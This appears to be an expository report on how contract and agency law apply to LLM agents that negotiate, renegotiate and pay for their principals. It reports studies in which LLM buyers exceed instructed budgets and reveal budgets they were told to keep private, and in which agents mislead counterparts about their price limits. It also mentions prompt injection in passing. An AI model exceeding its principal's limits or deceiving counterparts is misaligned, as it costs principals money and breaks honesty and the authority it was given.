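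The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* list much the same sources without ranking them. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, wrote the Principles for parties who want neutral rules or have not chosen any national law. Under Article 4.8, if the parties have not agreed on an important term, a court supplies one that is "appropriate in the circumstances", taking into account their intention, the nature and purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness.

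The word "flour" doesn't settle whether the chain agreed to buy heat-treated flour. The purpose of the contract might, since the cafes want to bake bread and heat treatment can weaken the gluten that bread needs. If the chain had accepted treated flour from the mill under an earlier contract, that would be strong evidence that treated flour qualifies. Agents whose principals have never traded with each other have no such history, so they have to rely more on trade custom and reasonableness.

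The default rules already cover some apparent gaps. If the last day for a delivery is a public holiday where the mill does business, article 1.12 of the Principles extends the period to the next business day. Article 6.1.11 makes each side bear the cost of performing its own obligations. The mill now has to heat-treat its flour to deliver it lawfully, so it pays for the treatment unless another rule gives it relief. An agent that knows these articles can deliberately leave such points out of the contract.

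Agents also leave better evidence than people do. Under the Principles, a court interpreting a contract takes account of the preliminary negotiations, and two LLM agents can keep a complete transcript of theirs. If a term is unclear, article 4.6 favours the reading that goes against the side that supplied it, and the transcript would show which agent that was. An agent that makes many loose proposals before reaching a deal may therefore be giving the other side material to use later. A clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement would limit this, though under article 2.1.17 the court could still use the transcript to interpret the text.

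### When the cost of performing jumps

The mill wants relief from a clear term in the flour contract, the price, because it has become very expensive to keep. This is not really a problem of a missing term. Legal systems differ on when to give such relief and what form it takes.

In the United States, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets the rule. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-615* excuses a seller when an event makes performance "impracticable" and the parties had assumed, as a basis of the contract, that no such event would happen. It can also excuse a seller whose good-faith compliance with a government order makes performance impracticable, even if the order later proves invalid.

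The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the section, narrow the excuse. Higher cost is not enough unless an unforeseen event has changed the "essential nature of the performance". A rise in the market price is not enough either, because a fixed price is meant to cover that risk. A severe shortage caused by war, embargo or a local crop failure may be enough. The excuse does not apply if the event was "sufficiently foreshadowed" at signing to count as an ordinary business risk.

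According to *Commercial Impracticability* (1990), American courts rarely excuse a seller, and then only when performing would cause a large out-of-pocket loss. One of its examples of a sufficient change is a 1,000 percent rise in input costs. The mill's cost has risen by 86 percent, so a court would probably hold it to the contract.

The Principles start from the same place. Under article 6.2.1, a party must perform even if doing so has become more onerous. Article 6.2.2 then makes an exception for hardship, which exists when events fundamentally alter the balance of the contract by raising one side's costs or reducing the value of what it receives. The events must also meet four conditions:

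- They happened, or became known to the disadvantaged side, after the contract was made.
- That side could not reasonably have taken them into account at the time.
- They are beyond its control.
- It did not assume the risk of them.

A party in hardship can request renegotiation under article 6.2.3. It must do so promptly and give its reasons, and the request does not entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail within a reasonable time, either side can go to court, and the court may end the contract or adapt it "with a view to restoring its equilibrium".

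French law adopted a similar rule only in October 2016, through article 1195 of the Civil Code. CMS's *L’imprévision en droit immobilier après la réforme du droit des obligations* explains that, since an 1876 case, French civil courts had refused to rewrite a contract when outside circumstances changed. Article 1195 applies when an unforeseeable change makes performance "excessively onerous", in French Business Law's translation, for a party who had not agreed to bear the risk. That party may ask to renegotiate but must keep performing meanwhile. If the talks fail and the parties cannot agree on a next step within a reasonable time, a judge can revise or end the contract at either party's request.

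| | US section 2-615 | UNIDROIT hardship articles | French article 1195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Performance as agreed is impracticable | Events have fundamentally altered the contract's balance | Performance is excessively onerous |
| Test of foresight | Both sides assumed that the event would not occur | The affected side could not reasonably have taken it into account | Nobody could have foreseen the change at signing |
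| Delivery during talks | An excused seller may delay or stop | Continues | Continues |
| What a court usually does | Excuses the seller or holds it to the contract | Ends or adapts the contract | Ends or revises the contract |

These rules are themselves at least partly defaults. When the French parliament considered removing the judge's power to revise contracts, *Amendement No CL4* (Houlié, 2018) defended that power partly on the ground that parties may freely exclude or modify the article. Two agents could therefore exclude the protection in one sentence. They could also adopt something like it by stating that the UNIDROIT Principles govern their contract, which would be an easy way to deal with events that neither agent has in mind.

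"Restoring equilibrium" would not settle the new price. It could mean sharing the extra 6 dollars of cost equally, which gives a price of 13, or keeping the old two-to-one split of the gains, which gives 14. It could even mean restoring the mill's old profit of 3 dollars a sack, but that gives a price of 16, at which the chain would rather buy elsewhere.

The foresight tests raise the harder question of what an AI agent could "reasonably" have taken into account. A court could decide that an LLM able to list contaminated grain as a risk when asked should have considered it, and then hardly any event would count as hardship. The court could instead judge the agent by what a sensible business would spend on looking ahead for a contract of that size. The texts allow both readings, though the second seems to fit "reasonably" better.

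*UCC Section 2-615* requires a US seller that wants the excuse to tell the buyer in good time that there will be a delay or no delivery, so the mill's agent should not go silent while it works out its position. Even a mill with no legal excuse may ask for a better price. According to CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2*, a market shift that turns a contract into a loss can be a good-faith reason to seek a modification.

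### Who bears the loss

Holding the mill to its contract or excusing it mostly determines who bears the higher price of flour, not whether the flour gets delivered. The usual damages for failing to deliver goods are the market price minus the contract price, so the mill, if held to its contract, would owe the chain 15 − 10 = 5 dollars for each sack it failed to deliver.

At a cost of 13 dollars, the mill loses 3 dollars by delivering and 5 by breaching, so it delivers. This is efficient because nobody else can supply the chain for less than 15. Suppose the heat treatment had raised the cost to 17 dollars. The mill would then lose 7 dollars by delivering and 5 by breaching, so it would breach and pay, and the chain would buy elsewhere. This is also efficient, since the other supplier's flour is cheaper than the mill's. In general, if the mill's cost is *c* and the market price is *m*, the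 mill delivers when *c* − 10 is less than *m* − 10. The contract price cancels out, so the mill delivers when *c* is less than *m*.

The chain gains 6 dollars a sack whether it gets flour worth 16 dollars for 10 or buys it elsewhere for 15 and receives 5 in damages.

If the law excuses the mill, the mill can stop delivering without paying anything. It will do so if its cost is 17 dollars a sack, and this does no harm. It will also stop delivering at the old price if its cost is 13 dollars, but then the two sides together lose 2 dollars a sack unless they agree on a new price.

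| Dollars a sack | Cafe chain | Mill | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 13, no excuse: mill delivers at 10 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Cost 13, excuse, no new deal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost 13, excuse, new price of 14 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost 17, no excuse: mill pays damages | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Cost 17, excuse | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If bargaining always worked, the flour would come from the cheapest supplier under either rule, and the choice of rule would affect only who bears the loss. But bargaining sometimes fails, so the damages rule has an advantage when the mill is still the cheapest supplier.

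Awarding damages has another advantage, which matters more for agents who don't trust each other's figures. A court can calculate damages from two easily proven prices without seeing the mill's books. The mill compares its own cost with the damages and acts accordingly. To excuse the mill, the court has to know that the cost is 13 dollars. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* quotes a similar example from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, in which the ideal rule would be to excuse a seller whenever its costs rise by more than 127 percent, but courts can't apply that rule if they can't measure the costs.

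But damages protect the chain only if the mill can pay them, and a mill that loses money on every sack for nine months may go bankrupt. Damages may also leave out losses that are hard to prove, such as lost sales to customers who find no bread and don't come back. And a rule that puts the whole loss on the mill makes sense mainly if the mill can bear it more cheaply than the chain, perhaps through insurance or because it sells to many buyers. Our mill has no other customer for these sacks, which makes it less suited to bear the loss.

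ContractSim did not include damages, so it is an inference that LLM agents would respond to them in line with the arithmetic. But the caterer that decided to breach based on a calculation would presumably have included a $5 liability in it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The foresight tests and the law of mistake depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide how to assess that knowledge when trading programs made the contracts.

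Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program to supply many of the offers on it. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the systems that depended on them. Its program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had traded on borrowed money were short of collateral, and bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program had offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked enough market data.

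Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine asked the court to fill a gap in the contract by implying a term that would let it cancel trades made at abnormal prices because of a technical fault. The court declined and left the express term unchanged.

Quoine also argued that there had been a mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side was badly mistaken about a term and the other knew it. The majority found that the mistake was about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the trades, but it also considered whose knowledge would matter. The programs did what their programmers had told them, so the court looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades. He had not set the price to profit from buyers he knew would be mistaken. Quoine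 therefore lost on the contract claim. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach fits a program with fixed rules much better than an LLM agent. Nobody at the mill chooses the agent's words or prices in advance, so a court may learn nothing about a particular offer from the programmer's state of mind. It might look instead at the principal's instructions, or at any record the agent kept of its reasoning. Mance's test would be easier to apply, because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind at the time of the trade. It would also give agents a simple rule to follow. If a counterpart's offer can be explained only by a fault, an agent should check it before accepting, since its principal may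 not be able to keep the gain.

### Can a language model read the contract?

Courts are slow, and a dispute over a week's flour is not worth a lawsuit. The two agents could instead write their terms in code that executes automatically, or in ordinary language and have another model interpret them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in a game called CT-Bench.

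Two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, while one who doesn't gets nothing. Both players can reach the goal alone on 20 of the 80 boards. Neither can on another 20, where each needs two chips from the other. Only the red player can on the remaining 40. The models had instructions to be selfish and cooperate only if they would gain.

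In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but may break the promise when the time comes. Before play starts, they can also negotiate a contract, in one of three forms:

- With coded trading terms, a judge model turns the agreement into a list of squares and who pays for each. Both players must approve the list. The software then moves the chips automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero.
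- With natural-language trading terms, the players negotiate over the same thing, but the record of their conversation is the contract. The judge model rereads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- With coded points terms, each player promises the other some of its points for reaching the goal, and the software transfers them at the end.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves. The table shows how often both players reached the goal, across all the boards.

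| Model | No contract | Coded trading | Natural-language trading | Coded points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% | 55% | 46% |
| Haiku-4.5 | 82% | 86% | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 95% | 94% | 62% | 99% |
| LLaMA Scout | 71% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 80% | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 68% | 29% | 28% |
| Average | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |

Coded trading terms raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum, and helped most where a model had cooperated badly without a contract. Natural-language terms barely changed the average, though scores rose for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-235B and fell sharply for LLaMA Maverick. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded trading terms and 46% with natural-language terms.

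The judge seems to have read the contracts well, so it was probably not at fault. Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, each a confusion between nearby squares. That count excludes any moves it wrongly refused. Contracts in both forms covered about the same number of squares, around 2.6 a game. The two players needed a total of four chips from each other, so the average contract fell short and they had to make further deals during play.

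Agents with natural-language contracts mostly behaved as if those contracts were complete, even though they had gaps. They proposed 1.4 further deals a game, compared with 3.0 under coded terms, and accepted half as many. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases, compared with 74% under coded terms.

The comparison is slightly flawed because players with coded terms also saw a summary and had to approve it, which may have shown them what was missing. If so, agents that write in ordinary language could get some of the benefit by listing what they have agreed on before they sign. The models also date from 2025, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each kind of contract. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, its completion rate with natural-language terms changed by 10 percentage points, but the ranking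 of the contracts stayed the same.

More importantly, the judge never had to fill a gap. If the contract did not cover a move, the game's default rule applied and each player paid its own way. The board was visible from the start, and nothing unforeseen happened. Wyse and colleagues expect that coded terms may do less well where people cannot foresee every outcome. The software would keep charging the chain 10 dollars a sack after the toxin, or keep requiring weekly deliveries while the road was under water.

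In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that language models can help courts find the ordinary meaning of words in context, measure how ambiguous a term is and fill gaps, at much lower cost than dictionaries and expert witnesses. They took contracts from well-known court cases and asked models what the disputed terms meant, including whether "flood" in an insurance policy covered the water that broke through the levees of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

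Later tests were less encouraging. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a completely different interpretation, and that the models' answers agreed only weakly to moderately with people's. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi similarly found that answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the method used to extract the answer. Newer models may be more consistent. But in a dispute between two agents, each side has an interest in phrasing the question to its own advantage, so sensitivity to wording is a worse fault here than in a neutral survey.

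The agents could reduce the problem by choosing the model and the form of the question when they sign, before either knows which answer would favor it. They could also have the model answer several versions of the question, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the text does not settle the matter. This might work for deciding whether heat-treated flour counts as flour, but it is much less promising for setting the new price. Even if the model returned $14 every time, nothing in the contract would make $14 a better reading than $13.50.

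## When may an agent decide alone, and when must it ask its principal?

The flour contract does not settle the new price, so somebody has to choose it. Suppose the chain will take 25 sacks a week for the remaining 40 weeks, or 1,000 sacks. The mill's agent proposes 14 dollars a sack, which adds 4,000 dollars to what the chain would pay under the contract. The owner of the chain told her agent to keep the cafes supplied with flour at a good price. She did not mention regulators, or a mill that wants to change a signed deal. Her agent can accept or refuse on its own, or it can ask her and wait.

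### How a human agent should read instructions

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the main US legal rules for human agents. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The agent must hold this belief when it acts, so an old instruction may no longer cover an act once circumstances have changed. Under section 3.09, authority ends when the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". If the owner has told a human purchasing manager to order extra flour whenever stocks run low, the manager should stop ordering once the regulator finds the toxin in this mill's grain.

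Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, an agent's authority also covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, even if the instruction doesn't mention them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, it should follow that meaning. Otherwise, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about.

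The manager could therefore accept a delivery on Tuesday instead of Monday without calling the owner. But he should ask her before agreeing to pay another 4,000 dollars, because the mill may still be legally bound to deliver at 10 dollars, and he has little reason to think that she wants to give up that right.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes that the agent has authority, if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". So the mill could not rely on the manager's own assurance that he may change prices, but it could probably rely on the owner having twice paid a higher price that the manager had agreed to.

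If the manager has neither kind of authority, the new price does not bind the owner unless she ratifies it. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* includes ratification by conduct, so she might ratify the price by paying the first invoice at 14 dollars.

Emergencies widen an agent's authority. According to Core2Learn's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a textbook chapter, an agent may do things that would normally need specific permission if the circumstances are unforeseen and reaching the principal is impracticable. For example, Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority. Part 5* says that a merchant's agent ordered to sell at a fixed price may sell perishable goods for less to prevent a greater loss. Putney, in *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, adds that a general agent has a duty to act in such cases, and that the extra authority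 ends with the emergency.

If the regulator halted all the mill's deliveries overnight while the owner was on a long flight, the manager could buy a few days' flour elsewhere at 15 dollars, but he could not sign a new contract for the year. An AI agent can nearly always message its principal within a second, but she may not answer in time.

### What carries over to software

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the principal. A language model is not a legal person, so it owes no enforceable duty of loyalty and nobody can sue it for exceeding its instructions. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". A company set up for an AI agent, as in the logo contract between ClawBank and Shodai's agents, is a legal person and could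 presumably be an agent in the full legal sense, but the model that runs it would still be a tool.

The rules for reading instructions do not depend on the agent being a legal person, so developers can use them as a specification. An LLM agent can consider whether its principal would still agree, much as a purchasing manager would. But a human agent may have to pay for a deal he was not allowed to make, which gives him a personal reason to be careful that an LLM agent lacks. The principal may also have less protection with an LLM agent, because she can disown a deal that her manager had no authority to make, whereas the law on automated contracting mostly treats a program's actions as those of the person using it.

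### Whose act is it?

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. It applies to changing and ending contracts as well as making them, so it would cover a new flour price that two agents agree on.

Under Article 7, a system's actions are attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute has not adopted them. Without an agreed procedure, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. The guide to the law lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings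 and who benefited. Attribution cannot be denied solely because the outcome was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers some relief. The other side cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

Suppose the chain's agent misplaces a decimal point and agrees to 140 dollars a sack. The owner could not reasonably have expected that, and the mill must have noticed, so the mill cannot hold her to it. This resembles Jonathan Mance's approach in *Quoine v B2C2*. If the agent agrees to 14 dollars, article 8 probably will not help the owner, because that price lies between the mill's cost of 13 dollars and the market price of 15, and the mill has no reason to suspect a mistake. The article also covers only unexpected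 actions by a system, so the ordinary rules on hardship and excuse still govern unexpected events such as the toxin.

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms, so the usual default rules still fill the gaps. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent. If a program makes a mistake while dealing with another program, its principal mostly has to rely on the general law of mistake.

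Under either text, a limit in the owner's private instructions to her agent gives her little protection against the mill. She needs a limit that the agent cannot cross or that the mill can see.

### Limits in payment protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to provide such limits. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

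Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user who is present signs the final purchase herself. If she will be away, she signs an "open" mandate listing her constraints. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code, not a language model, to check that it satisfies her constraints. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, so it treats every LLM as a potential attacker.

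For the flour contract, the owner could name the mill as the only payee and allow 52 weekly payments of up to 250 dollars each. At 14 dollars a sack, the weekly bill is 350 dollars, so the check fails. What happens next depends on the type of error:

- "Invalid_mandate" means that the mandate does not authorise the action. AP2 treats this as final.
- "Unresolved_constraint" means that whoever is checking the mandate does not recognise a constraint, or cannot tell whether the purchase satisfies it. The purchase fails, but the merchant or payment company can bring the user back to approve it directly.

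A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs can also require her to return and confirm. But if a price is over the limit, the payment stops. The agent may then ask its principal for a new mandate, though the protocol does not require it to.

AP2 controls only payments, so the chain's agent could still agree to 14 dollars in conversation and later find that it cannot pay. The chain might then be in breach of a contract at a price its owner never approved. Showing the mill the limit beforehand should reduce this risk, because the mill could hardly claim to have relied on a promise it knew the agent was not allowed to make.

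A loose mandate also causes problems. Suppose that, to avoid interruptions, the owner had allowed up to 400 dollars a week within a total budget of 13,000 dollars. The first 12 weeks cost 3,000 dollars. Weekly payments at the new price of 350 dollars would then go through for another 28 weeks before the budget ran out, and she might not hear about the increase until then. The check on goods is equally literal. It compares product codes, so heat-treated flour passes only if the mill keeps the old code.

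Other protocols let an agent or a merchant pause for a person's input. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, part of a shared standard for online purchases, lets a business mark an order as needing the buyer's review. The agent's platform then hands the order to the buyer. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists "input required" as a state in which a task stops until the user provides more information. The agent still has to recognise when an unforeseen problem, such as a toxin in stored grain, is a good reason to stop.

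### How often agents exceed their limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested whether agents respect a budget when only their instructions require it. Nine LLMs bargained over the prices of 50 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Sellers had instructions not to sell below an estimated wholesale cost, and buyers had instructions to reject any deal above their budget. The five budget levels ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

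The table shows how often each model broke its limit, as a percentage.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so the rates with tight budgets must be higher than these averages. Buyers mostly broke their limits when keeping to them would have prevented a deal, which is also when a principal needs the limits most. Stronger models overspent less often, though o3 and o4-mini did so more often than the small GPT-4o-mini. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

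Some buyers also paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budget was 20% above it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models all did this to some degree. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that overpayment often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its price towards that figure. A hard limit like AP2's would have blocked the purchases above budget, but not these, which were within budget.

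Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a difference of almost 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of this is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. Even so, an owner who sets a generous limit so that her agent will rarely have to ask may pay higher prices.

The buyers could accept, reject or keep bargaining, but they could not consult their principals. Some of them, especially Qwen2.5-7B with a low budget, kept haggling up to the 30-round limit after the seller had stated its lowest price, which would have been an obvious time to ask. The experiment therefore measures how often agents overstep when they have no one to consult. To test whether agents ask at the right times, researchers would have to let them ask and impose a penalty for each question.

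### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask its principal when deciding alone has a greater expected loss than asking. If *p* is the chance that the agent's own decision is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the loss from asking, including from the delay, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose the chain's agent believes that the mill will go bankrupt if it has to deliver at 10 dollars. Accepting 14 is then probably right, but the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, the chain would overpay by 4 dollars on each of 1,000 sacks, so the expected loss from accepting is 0.2 × 4,000 = 800 dollars. The agent should ask the owner, since waiting for an answer would cost only 500 dollars (perhaps because the cafes have to buy some flour from a shop).

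The agent would do no better by refusing on its own. If the mill then failed, the chain would have to buy elsewhere at 15 dollars a sack, 1 dollar more than the mill's offer. There is an 80 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars this way, so the expected loss is again 800 dollars.

With the same delay, the agent could accept alone if its chance of error were below 12.5 percent, or if fewer than 625 sacks remained. The agents in Project Deal did not ask for approval, which the rule would probably allow because little was at stake in most second-hand sales. Emergency authority also fits the rule, because when food is about to spoil, waiting causes a larger loss than a wrong guess.

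The rule is only as reliable as its three numbers, and the loss is often the hardest to judge. The loss depends on how long a mistake lasts before somebody can correct it. If the chain's agent accepts 14 dollars for one week only, a mistake costs 4 dollars on each of 25 sacks, or 100 dollars, and the expected loss is 20 dollars. The agent could accept that price for the week at once and ask the owner about the other 975 sacks. It should state clearly that the price is temporary, because a court may otherwise treat the payment as evidence of what the parties agreed.

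The owner should require her approval for acts that cannot be undone, such as ending the contract if the mill would then close, however unlikely the agent thinks a mistake is. If a mistake would cost 200,000 dollars, asking is worthwhile when the agent's chance of error is 1 percent but not when it is 0.1 percent, and the agent probably cannot tell these apart. Average losses are also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the business.

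Agents may also be badly calibrated, meaning that their estimated chances of error don't match how often they are wrong. Suppose a mistake would cost the owner 4,000 dollars and asking costs 500. If the true chance of error is 20 percent but the agent estimates 5, it calculates an expected loss of 200 dollars and goes ahead. The true expected loss is 800 dollars, 300 more than the cost of asking. An agent that estimates 20 percent when the true chance is 5 asks, and wastes 300 dollars on average. Agents could correct their estimates using records of how often the owner overruled them in similar cases, but an unforeseen event has few similar cases. It therefore seems safer for an agent to raise its estimate of error when a situation is new.

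The rule also assumes that asking removes the error, but some principals approve everything. If the owner taps "yes" without reading, the delay costs the chain 500 dollars and the expected loss is still 800. If she catches half of the agent's mistakes, asking saves 400 dollars, which is less than the delay costs. If a chance *q* of error remains after she answers, the agent should ask only when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. It can lower *q* by asking less often and by giving her a real choice. For example, "Pay the mill 4,000 dollars more, or hold it to 10 dollars and risk losing it?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Approve the revised terms?"

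A counterpart that knows the rule can exploit it. The mill's agent might threaten to stop deliveries within the hour, which raises the cost of waiting from 500 to 1,000 dollars. The expected loss from accepting is still 800, so the chain's agent now accepts without asking. The mill's agent could also raise the price by 50 cents at a time. Each step has an expected loss of only 0.2 × 500 = 100 dollars, so the chain's agent never asks, and after eight steps it is paying 14 dollars. To prevent this, the chain's agent should count all changes since the owner's last approval as one decision.

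Deadlines need a different answer. Under the UNIDROIT and French hardship rules, the mill has to keep delivering during talks, so its threat is weaker. Elsewhere, the agents could agree when they sign that the old terms continue while either of them consults its principal. After the toxin, this would cost the mill 75 dollars a week (3 dollars on each of 25 sacks). But the chain would save 100 dollars each week it paid 10 dollars a sack instead of 14, so its agent would have a reason to wait as long as possible for an answer. The clause would therefore need a time limit, perhaps a few days.

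## How can agents reopen a deal without one exploiting the other?

Suppose the owner of the cafe chain tells her agent to negotiate a new price with the mill, and the law excuses the mill, so without a new deal it will stop delivering and pay nothing. The agent needs to know which prices are better than no deal, and whether to believe the mill's figure of 13 dollars a sack.

### The prices that beat no deal

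Any price between the mill's cost of 13 dollars and the market price of 15 leaves both sides at least as well off as ending the deal, so these prices form the bargaining range. The two sides together gain 2 dollars a sack at any price in that range.

The usual way to choose a price within the range comes from the mathematician John Nash. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. At a price of *p*, the chain gains 15 − *p* and the mill gains *p* − 13. The product is 0.75 at 13.50 dollars, 1 at 14 and 0.75 again at 14.50, so the solution is 14 dollars. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions:

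- No other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- Measuring one side's payoff in different units changes nothing.
- Removing outcomes that the two sides would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

When both sides bargain only over money and neither minds risk, the solution splits the gain equally.

Keeping the contract's old two-to-one split of the gains also gave a price of 14 dollars, but only by coincidence. The Nash price depends on what each side can do without the other, so if another supplier offered flour at 14.50, that price would fall to 13.75, while the two-to-one split would still give 14. If the mill had no legal excuse, the chain could insist on delivery at 10 dollars or claim damages, so it would not benefit from a higher price unless the mill was about to go bankrupt.

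### What a false claim earns

Now suppose the mill already owned heat-treatment equipment, so a sack still costs it 7 dollars, but its agent claims 13. The true bargaining range is 7 to 15, and an equal split would set the price at 11. If the chain's agent believes the claim, it agrees to 14, so the lie earns the mill 3 dollars a sack more than an honest split. Since the mill's costs never rose, it probably had no excuse and so should have delivered at 10. Compared with delivering at that price, the lie earns the mill an extra 4 dollars a sack, or 4,000 dollars over the remaining 1,000 sacks.

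Each extra dollar of claimed cost raises the equal-split price by 50 cents, until the claim reaches $15 and the chain prefers to buy elsewhere.

The lie itself only moves money from the chain to the mill, but the chain's attempts to protect itself create waste. Suppose its agent can either agree to 14 dollars or insist on 10. If it agrees, the chain gains 2 dollars a sack whether or not the claim is true. If it insists, a lying mill backs down and the chain gains 6, but an honest mill stops delivering and the chain gains only 1. If *q* is the chance that the claim is false, insisting gains the chain an average of 6*q* + (1 − *q*), which is more than 2 when *q* is above one fifth. Above that level, the chain does better to refuse every claim, and honest mills lose a deal that would have benefited both sides.

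LLM agents do mislead each other about their price limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained against copies of themselves over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In some games, one agent knew both sides' limits, while its opponent knew only its own limit and the range from which the first agent's was drawn. A judge model rated the informed agents' honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". In one game, a seller that could accept $1.29 for rice offered $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

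But the informed agents ended up with only 28% to 42% of the gains, although theory predicts that they should have taken most of them. The uninformed agents often opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit, while the informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. So the chain's uninformed agent might do well just by bargaining hard. But it would have no range of likely costs for a treatment that nobody had planned for, so it might be more inclined to trust the mill's figure.

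When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its bargaining profit, it got better deals but became less truthful. Training buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced the total gains. Agents also appear to mislead selectively. In the supply-chain experiment of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers who privately expected high demand presented themselves as low-demand buyers in an average of 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand really was low.

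### Why the power to reopen can prevent investment

The honest mill, whose cost is 13 dollars a sack, could install its own treatment line for 2,000 dollars. The line would cut its cost to 10 dollars a sack and save 3,000 dollars over the remaining 1,000 sacks. Suppose the mill has agreed to a price of 14 dollars a sack, but the chain can abandon that price at any time.

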